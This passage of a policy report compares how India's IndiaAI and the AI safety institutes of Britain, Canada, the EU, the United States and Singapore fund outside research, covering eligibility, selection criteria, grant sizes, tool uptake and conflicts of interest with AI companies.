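- **Security and privacy:** whether an attacker can extract private data or copy the model.

This is far more specific than either description of an ethical framework. For the third area, a tester could ask a health chatbot the same questions in Hindi and in a less common language, with background noise added to both, and compare the share of dangerous answers. IndiaAI also asked for clear reporting of the worst case. An average alone could look acceptable because most users speak a major language.

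| Condition | 2023 call | Stress-testing call |
|---|---|---|
| Longest funding | Two years | One year |
| Largest grant | No figure in the call | ₹1 crore (₹10 million) |
| Groups of criteria | Five | Eight |
| Minimum age of a company | Five years, or two for a start-up | Two years |
| Non-profit organisations | Not listed | Eligible |
| Excluded work | Other research areas | Concept notes without a usable tool; benchmarks that cannot be reused; ordinary load testing |

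The three new groups of criteria cover technical quality, data relevance and adoption. Reviewers ask whether the data reflect the social, economic and cultural conditions of the intended users, and whether the team has a practical plan for getting people to use the tool. Both questions fill gaps in the 2023 criteria. IndiaAI still did not give weights for the criteria or name the reviewers, but it said that shortlisted applicants might have to present their work.

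The rule against concept notes would exclude an ethical framework made up of questions and procedures, with no software, even if hospitals could use it immediately. The rule makes sense for stress tests, but a future call on ethics would need a different one.

A tight budget also limits what a team can attempt. Twenty grants of the maximum size would use almost all of the ₹20.46 crore set aside for the whole safety pillar. Grantees cannot use the money to buy computers, and IndiaAI does not supply computing power. They may be able to rent it on the ministry's subsidised platform, for which the ministry quoted an average price of ₹115 an hour for a graphics processor in March 2025. At that price, a tenth of the largest grant would pay for one processor for a year. That could be enough to test small models, but probably not to run many long trials on large ones.

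Grantees own the intellectual property they create, and government bodies can use it without royalties for non-commercial purposes. But IndiaAI may take over ownership "in the interest of Indian sovereignty, without any compensation". A company might hesitate to put its best ideas into a project on those terms. Investigators "wishing to publish" must acknowledge the funding and send IndiaAI a copy. Grantees must report progress to IndiaAI at least every six months, but they are not required to disclose anything to the public.

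As of late July 2026, the ministry still counted 13 approved projects, according to a summary by Ease My Prep, an Indian exam-preparation site. That is the sum of the eight and five projects from the earlier calls, so the total includes no stress-testing award.

### Partners who set up cells

In May 2025, IndiaAI issued the safety institute's own call, inviting organisations to become long-term partners rather than to suggest projects. Each partner would have its own cell to do part of the institute's technical work. Universities, companies, trusts, start-ups and government agencies could each submit one proposal if they had technical expertise in AI and suitable facilities.

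A project grantee proposes a task and then carries it out, but a partner waits for the institute to assign one. fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, summarised what the institute would consider when dividing the work:

- the partner's expertise;
- the areas in which it offered to help;
- its detailed proposal for each area;
- the people it planned to put in its cell;
- the institute's own work plan.

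IndiaAI expects the division of work to change as AI does. If a new model made voice fraud easier, the institute could ask a cell with speech researchers to build a test within weeks, instead of spending most of a year on another call. This is the main attraction of the hub-and-spoke design, but a university has to find staff before it knows what they will do, and speech specialists cannot easily switch to testing credit models.

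The arrangement also needs a hub that can set priorities, compare the cells' results and notice when two cells measure the same thing differently. A dozen Indian cells could easily get conflicting scores for the same model, as the institutes did in the Network's first joint test. A cell inside an AI company might also write the benchmark that customers use to judge that company's products. The call does not explain how the institute would prevent this.

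IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of the partners it chose. A project grant does not make an institution a partner, so IIT Jodhpur is not a cell merely because it holds grants from both of IndiaAI's project calls. Grant holders would still be natural candidates, because under the January 2025 plan partners would join the hub and take up projects in the same pillar. The institute may not have been ready to assign work.

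### Which tools arrived, and does anyone use them?

In June 2025, Bhatia promised that four tools would appear between September and December on AIKosh, the government's platform for AI data and software. Elets eGov reported that they would cover machine learning, bias mitigation, risk evaluation and fairness assessment. "Machine learning" was probably a mistake for "machine unlearning", the subject of the IIT Jodhpur project.

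The fairness tool, named Nishpaksh after the Hindi word for "impartial", is the clearest result so far. It is available on AIKosh, calculates fairness metrics for protected groups and produces a report in line with the TEC standard. In *Nishpaksh*, a January 2026 paper on the tool, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal argue that toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn often do not fit local regulations and national priorities. Agarwal, who worked at TEC when the Fairness Score was proposed, is now at the telecoms department.

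According to IIIT Delhi, Nishpaksh currently works only with supervised models (those that learn from examples with known answers) on tabular data (data in rows and columns). A bank could use it to test a tool that predicts repayment from loan applications, but the project does not yet provide a fairness test for a chatbot that answers farmers in Telugu.

In autumn 2026, AIKosh listed 12 tools in its AI safeguards category, and only one of them, Nishpaksh, came from the 13 funded projects. The others may have appeared elsewhere or may still be in development. The projects chosen in October 2025 had been running for at most a little over a year. But projects from the 2023 call were given two years, and about that long has passed since the winners were announced.

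| Tool on AIKosh | Views | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nishpaksh | 1,100 | 4 |
| Responsible AI Toolkit: hallucination | 435 | 58 |
| Responsible AI Toolkit: fairness and bias | 125 | 17 |
| Responsible AI Toolkit: red teaming | 110 | 5 |

Nishpaksh had more views than any other tool in the category but only four downloads. If each view was a different person, about one visitor in seven downloaded the fairness module of the Responsible AI Toolkit, compared with one in 275 for Nishpaksh. People may also get Nishpaksh from its developers, in which case these figures understate its use. Still, the downloads are not evidence that banks, hospitals or ministries have adopted it, and AIKosh lists no organisation that has.

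The low use is not surprising, since nobody is required to use the tool. In September 2025, IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, said the tools would let developers test their own applications for breaches of AI principles or guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing*. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues had planned a more demanding process, in which a designated outside agency would audit a system and issue a certificate. Buyers could then have asked for the certificate, which would have given developers a reason to run the test. Nishpaksh can produce the report for such an audit, but India would still need an auditor to check it and a regulator or a large customer, perhaps one of the 62 ministries with plans for AI, to require it.

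## How other institutes fund and select outside work

Most institutes that have sought outside help have asked for measurements or safeguards rather than work on ethics. The clearest exception is Canada, where the research arm of the safety institute asked scholars in 2025 which ethical frameworks AI needs and published the weight of each selection criterion. Britain has run three grant programmes with different rules, and the European Union buys its tests under contract. The United States and Singapore also bring outsiders together to work on shared problems.

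### Britain's first grants were about society

In May 2024 the British institute offered grants for research on systemic AI safety, which concerns what happens to hospitals, markets and public services when they depend on AI. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited researchers from any field. They had to be based in Britain and have a host organisation, such as a university, business, civil society group or government body, but their teams could include foreign collaborators. The programme was worth £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

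The UK AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes modest goals for the first phase, which did not include finished tools. The institute wanted an initial understanding of the risks in important sectors, a wider research community, and a list of promising mitigations to promote later.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact. The institute made the final choice of 20 projects, giving each up to £200,000 for about a year's work. These awards total at most £4 million of the £8.5 million, so most of the money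 was presumably for later phases.

The institute's staff could choose only from proposals that an outside panel had already approved, so they could not favour an applicant whom the panel had rejected. They could still pass over a proposal that the panel liked.

The winners came from many fields. One team planned to develop training on AI risks for union workers. A team at the University of Nottingham planned to work out how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A project by Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities was about "ethically informed" safety in the public sector. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang set out to apply Chang's idea of parity to AI decisions. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they are not equally good, as may be true of two careers. A system that puts every option on a single scale cannot represent parity,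 and neither can India's single Fairness Score.

The institute chose these projects after it had stopped working on bias. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the institute had also changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed mentions of "unequal outcomes". The grants fit the new wording. They cover disinformation, privacy, workers and courts, but no project has bias or discrimination in its title.

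### The Challenge Fund drew researchers closer to the institute

The institute opened its second programme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025. The UK government described it as a £5 million fund for research on threats such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for universities and non-profit organisations, including foreign ones. The institute had therefore dropped the rule that applicants must be based in Britain, but it excluded businesses. However, a contracts notice by the UK AI Security Institute (2025) marks the fund as suitable for small businesses and unsuitable for voluntary organisations and social enterprises, which is almost the opposite of the eligibility rules on the *Grants* page.

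Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund first submitted a short expression of interest. If the institute shortlisted them, a staff member called a research sponsor spent about two weeks helping them improve the proposal. The official timetable in *AISI Challenge Fund* allows four weeks for the first stage and four for the final decision, so a successful team could have its answer within about ten weeks. IndiaAI took eight months or more to give an answer after closing each of its two project calls.

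A sponsor can steer a project towards something the institute needs. For example, a university team proposing a general study of how people get past a model's safeguards might learn from its sponsor which kinds of model the institute finds hardest to test. But researchers may start to write what they think the sponsor wants to hear. Sponsors may also become attached to proposals they helped to write, so somebody else should decide which ones to fund.

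Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This requirement is sensible but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it.

The institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. It used to pay at the end of a project, which small organisations could not easily afford. A charity that hires a researcher must still cover the first month's salary itself, but no longer a whole year's.

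### A larger fund with company money

The third British programme, the Alignment Project, is much bigger. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK AI Security Institute sought "mitigations" for the risks from systems that do not, according to its listing *The Alignment Project*. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply.

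The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out five criteria:

- relevance to the project's aims;
- feasibility within the time and budget;
- innovation beyond small improvements to existing work;
- "actionable" results, with a plan for getting them to people who could use them;
- a team and resources likely to deliver.

Each criterion has a short explanation but no weighting. Shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor for four weeks. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, so sponsors did not judge work they had helped to write.

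The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. The UK AI Security Institute planned to announce the shortlist only a week later, which left little time to read proposals that arrived near the deadline. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, so around 700 teams did not have to write a full proposal, and it funded 60. Fewer than one in 13 applications therefore received funding, compared with about six in ten of those shortlisted.

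Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. With about £27 million for 60 projects, the average was around £450,000, more than twice the largest grant from either of the earlier programmes. A package could include computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers as well as cash.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead another project, on the rules and incentives around AI systems. Unlike a human employee's memory, an AI system's memory can be designed, and the project includes the question of what a system should remember and forget about its users.

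Other governments used the project to fund research without running their own competitions. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined as a funder, but the size of its contribution is not public. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada funded four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

In one of the Canadian projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, which could directly help institutes that test models. If testers ask a model 1,000 questions and it never gives a dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. At that rate, a service that answers a million similar questions a day would give about 3,000 dangerous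 answers. Ruling out a rate of one in a million this way would take about three million questions. Statisticians already have better tools for rare events, and Jiang plans to adapt them to language models.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners, it said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the roughly 740 unsuccessful teams may have been improving their proposals for the summer round.

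### Canada asked for ethical frameworks and published the weights

The Canadian government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent research programme for the country's AI safety institute, which has a total budget of C$50 million. One expected result listed in the government's *Grants and Contributions* database is that the research will give policymakers knowledge about AI safety.

CIFAR began with mainly technical work. In *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, Brooks (2025) describes ten projects that each received C$100,000 for a year. In one, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safety systems for laboratories that run experiments by themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme had spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects by the end of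 2025. The other two were probably the networks CIFAR launched that November, one on AI-generated evidence in court and one on linguistic inequality.

In October 2025 CIFAR opened a call for the social sciences and humanities. The ethics section of its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) begins with the question of which "ethical and legal frameworks" should underpin the design, use and evaluation of AI, particularly when the stakes are high. Applicants could also study what alignment with human values means in different cultures, or what AI regulators could learn from aviation and nuclear power.

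CIFAR required the lead applicant to be an expert in a field such as law, philosophy, sociology or economics, and to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university. It encouraged applicants to find a technical partner and offered to introduce them to one. India's ministry instead required applicants to have an existing laboratory, which favoured engineers.

CIFAR also told applicants the weight of each criterion. The table applies those weights to reviewers' marks out of ten for two imaginary proposals.

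| Criterion | Weight | New team, excellent idea | Established team, ordinary idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality and significance | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| Potential societal impact | 35% | 9 | 6 |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% | 5 | 10 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 6 | 9 |
| Range of disciplines in the team | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| **Weighted score** | | **7.75** | **7.15** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **7.2** | **7.6** |

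The new team wins with CIFAR's weights but would lose if every criterion counted equally. Applicants to CIFAR could work this out before spending weeks on a proposal, but applicants to India's call could not, because it had no weights. However, CIFAR's heaviest criterion is a forecast, so reviewers may reward the team that makes the boldest promises about its effect on society.

CIFAR's research council and outside experts assessed the proposals. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects, each at up to C$70,000 a year for two years, but chose eight, worth over C$1 million in total. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) announced them in March 2026, four and a half months after the deadline.

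Although the call was about ethics and society, four of the eight are experiments that measure how people respond to AI. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto, for instance, will test whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single conversation does. Michael Inzlicht will look for the point at which a chatbot's show of empathy makes people trust its medical advice too much.

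Other projects come closer to an ethical framework. A team led by Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern the AI systems that affect them. It combines the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources with the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, the founding law of a confederacy of Indigenous nations. The team includes a researcher at the First Nations University and a member of the Secwepemc Nation, and will test the framework in a real setting. Another team is developing standards for certifying AI for professional roles in fields such as healthcare and finance.

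Lemieux's project addresses who has the right to choose the principles, a question that neither a fairness score nor the Indian criteria cover. Its answer is specific to certain communities, so another country could not adopt it unchanged. A group designing a framework for welfare offices in India could still borrow its method by starting with the people the decisions will affect.

### The EU buys tests that companies cannot see

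The EU's AI Office hires contractors to provide evidence for enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society affect each other. The sixth is for software to test agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total value at €9.08 million.

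For the five risk lots, the European Commission specified what it wanted in detail:

- workshops with the office to describe how harm could occur and to set thresholds;
- new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use;
- existing public tests, fitted into the same description of the risks;
- a standard procedure and reporting template;
- red teaming, uplift studies and other complex tests on request;
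- regular briefings on new models, incidents and methods.

The winners have to deliver the items on this list, though the Commission left room for surprises by including tests on request.

The first lot, on weapons, went to a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI, with SecureBio and the risk-management organisation SaferAI as partners. FAR.AI Staff (2026) said in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that the consortium would give the office threat descriptions, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the contract on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford, the latter outside the EU. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026)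 says the work will include a technical toolkit for checking compliance.

Keeping test questions private prevents companies from training their models on them, but also prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. If the Commission fined a company because its model failed a private test, the company would probably demand to see the test in court, and the office might then have to choose between defending the fine and keeping the questions private.

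Setting the thresholds is a different problem because it is partly an ethical choice, as in the lending example. The Commission is asking contractors to help choose thresholds for risks that could affect everyone in the EU. The contractors can supply evidence and suggest a number, but the AI Office should explain publicly why it accepts that number, even if the test stays secret.

Britain and the United States also buy outside work. DSIT gave notice that it was considering a £19.5 million framework agreement that would let the British institute order frontier AI research services from several suppliers. According to SecureBio (2026), the American centre had awarded it work on the same kind of evaluations before it received its European contract.

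### The United States and Singapore bring outsiders together

Companies, universities and non-profits join NIST's AI consortium by signing a research agreement. Early members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their membership gives the American centre access to people it could not afford to hire. It also favours organisations that can spare staff, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to lend them than charities do.

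Public comment is open to more people. By February 2026, NIST had released the centre's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2) for comment. Respondents did not need a laboratory, a host organisation or a track record.

The Network drew on this draft for its July guide, so a commenter who persuaded the centre to change a definition might also affect how testers in Kenya or Japan work. But a consultation improves an existing text. It would be a poor way to get a new test built in Telugu, because building one takes months of paid work by Telugu speakers.

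In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They paired specialist testing firms with companies that already used generative AI. For example, a hospital that used a tool to summarise patients' records could work with a tester to decide which omissions would be dangerous and then check the summaries for them.

The pairs worked on real applications, so the testers had to deal with messy data, busy staff and filters around the model, as Singapore's institute recommends. The method also brings in the people who will use the result, whom India's first call left out. Its weakness is that companies volunteer their own systems and bear the consequences of the findings, so those with something to hide are unlikely to take part. Such a pilot is therefore better for developing methods than for finding out how safe AI is in general.

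### The programmes beside India's first call

Two Indian calls asked for ethical frameworks. The first column shows the 2023 call because its published criteria are fuller.

| | India, 2023 | UK Systemic grants | UK Challenge Fund | UK-led Alignment Project | Canada, October 2025 | EU tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theme** | Ten topics, including ethical frameworks | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure | Security, misuse and safeguards | Keeping AI under human control | Social, ethical and legal questions | Tests for five types of risk; software for testing agents |
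| **Who may apply** | Universities, research bodies, companies | Universities, companies, civil society, government bodies | Universities, research bodies, non-profits | Universities, start-ups, non-profits, independent teams | One or two academics, led from the social sciences or humanities | Contractors |
| **Foreigners** | Partners only with approval; companies must be 51% Indian-owned | As partners | Yes | Yes | As partners | Some among the winners |
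| **Stated criteria** | Eleven questions, no weights | Merit and potential impact | Fit with priorities, route to impact, need for the money | Five, no weights | Five, with weights | – |
| **Reviewers** | Unnamed committee | Over 150 outsiders, a panel with a named chair, then the institute | – | Expert reviewers and a board; funders may also score | CIFAR's research council and outside experts | – |
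| **Size of award** | No figure in the call | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1m | Up to C$140,000 | €9.08m for six lots |
| **Published results** | 8 projects from a reported 2,000 proposals | 20 from over 300 | – | 60 from over 800 | 8 projects | Winners of at least two lots |
| **Use of the outputs** | One tool on the government's platform, with four downloads | Meant to guide policy and safeguards | Possible use in testing models | Meant to reach developers and policymakers | Reports and talks to CIFAR | Enforcement of the AI Act |

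India's applicants had by far the lowest chance of funding, about one in 250 if the official total is right, compared with roughly one in 15 for the British systemic grants. A short first stage, as in the later British programmes, would have spared most of them the long application form and left reviewers more time for the best proposals.

India and Canada both reserve public money for their own researchers, which Canada does by requiring lead applicants to work at Canadian universities. India is unusual in also requiring approval for each foreign partnership. Two of Canada's eight sociotechnical projects have team members from Cornell University in the United States. India's rule may protect sensitive data, but it makes it harder for teams to learn from countries with more experience of testing.

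Britain could open the Alignment Project to the world because a good method for controlling AI is useful wherever it comes from. A test for caste bias in a welfare system needs people who know India, so a completely open competition would suit India's calls less well. Letting Indian teams choose their foreign partners freely would bring most of the benefit of an open competition.

### Who asks for ethics, and who gets it?

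Only the Indian and Canadian programmes in the table explicitly include ethics. The EU asks for evaluations of sociotechnical risks, which can address many of the same questions but must produce evidence that a regulator can use. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project fund security research and safeguards. For Britain's systemic grants, the institute asked how society could withstand AI's effects, and it funded some researchers who work on ethics.

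Naming ethical frameworks in a call for proposals is not enough to get them. India asked for them twice and selected a fairness tool and a project on gender bias, while Canada asked once and selected at least one project on how a community should govern AI. The difference probably lies in who could win funding. In Canada, ethics proposals did not compete with deepfake detectors for the same money, and a philosopher or a lawyer could lead one without a laboratory. Reviewers also gave more than a third of the marks for effects on society, which applicants can promise as easily for a framework as for software.

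The Canadian projects, however, have only just begun and may lead only to academic papers that no hospital or ministry reads, while India already has a tool that people can download. The Canadian work can fairly be judged by whether anyone outside the research teams is using Lemieux's framework when the grant ends in about 2028.

### Do institutes use what they pay for?

A sceptic could argue that the institutes will never use most of the research they fund, and the evidence so far does little to refute this. The British institute told Challenge Fund applicants only that their work "could be" applied to model testing. In Canada, Davidson's account of the first year highlights a tool against disinformation, work on the risks of companion chatbots and a study of 11 leading models. All three may be valuable, but Davidson does not report that the government has changed a test or a policy because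 of them.

Alignment Project grantees must submit a final evaluation. CIFAR grantees must report after the first year and again at the end, and present their findings to CIFAR's research council. A funder can use these reports to check whether a team did what it promised, but not whether anyone needed the work.

The usual reply is that research produces results slowly and unpredictably. On this view, it made sense for the British institute to fund 60 projects because it did not know in 2025 which method would keep advanced AI under control, and the fund will have been worthwhile even if only one or two succeed. Grants also train people. Each of CIFAR's first ten grants could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, some of whom an institute might later hire.

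This reply works for alignment, where nobody has a reliable solution, but less well for tests and ethical frameworks, which exist to be used. A fairness test fails if no bank runs it, however good the research behind it. The EU's approach is better for these because the office that orders the tools needs them to carry out a legal duty. The contracts began only recently, so the office has yet to show that it will use the tools. If it does, tenders will have an advantage over grants that no amount of reporting can make up for.

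Tenders create their own kind of waste because they fix tasks in advance. The Commission set its tasks in 2025 for contracts that run until about 2028, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Regular briefings and tests on request should help, but a contractor has little reason to say that a benchmark it has agreed to deliver is no longer worth building.

### When companies help to pay

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. The British institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies it is supposed to judge help pay for its grants. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to *How to apply*.

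OpenAI said its money would affect how many projects the institute chose, but not which ones, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The dates support this for the first round. The institute published its research priorities in July 2025 and planned to make its decisions in November, but did not announce OpenAI as a funder until it named the winners. OpenAI could have been privately involved earlier, but there is no sign of it. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, however, were funders from the start.

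Companies can shape research by funding some subjects and not others, which may be a bigger worry than their influence over individual awards. AI developers already want to solve alignment, since they cannot sell systems that ignore instructions. They have less reason to fund work on whether their products displace workers or whether regulators should be able to block a release. The institute's largest fund is the one with company money, while its grants on society and work came from a smaller programme. The companies did not necessarily cause this difference, because the government had its own security reasons for caring about control over AI.

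Refusing OpenAI's share would have left the Alignment Project with funding for about 12 fewer projects of average size. The money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's testers, which makes it less dangerous than a payment to the institute itself would be. Co-funding also hasn't made the companies and the institute especially obliging to each other. Anthropic was among the project's first funders, but in September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model for testing.

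The institute could reduce the remaining doubt by publishing who paid for each project and how each funder scored it. Researchers could then see whether a company scored proposals that might embarrass it lower than the expert reviewers did. Losing applicants might object to the release of their scores, but the institute could leave out their names.

Outsiders can also contribute without funding, through consortia and public comment. In a consortium, a company's engineers may help write the methods that others will use to judge its models. Excluding them would make the methods worse, because they know things about those models that nobody else does. Public comment lets outsiders notice a definition that suits the industry too well, if some of them have time to read the draft. A small grant for charities and academics who respond would make that more likely.

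Contractors can also have conflicts of interest. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release and is also building biological tests for the EU, which may use them on OpenAI's models. Few organisations have this expertise, and one that had never worked with a new model would probably write poor tests for it. But SecureBio needs companies to keep giving it access, and the EU needs to know that this will not lead SecureBio to soften its tests. In June 2026, the AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to ask experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be when they assess models under the EU's code of practice. The office could reasonably hold its own contractors to the same rules.
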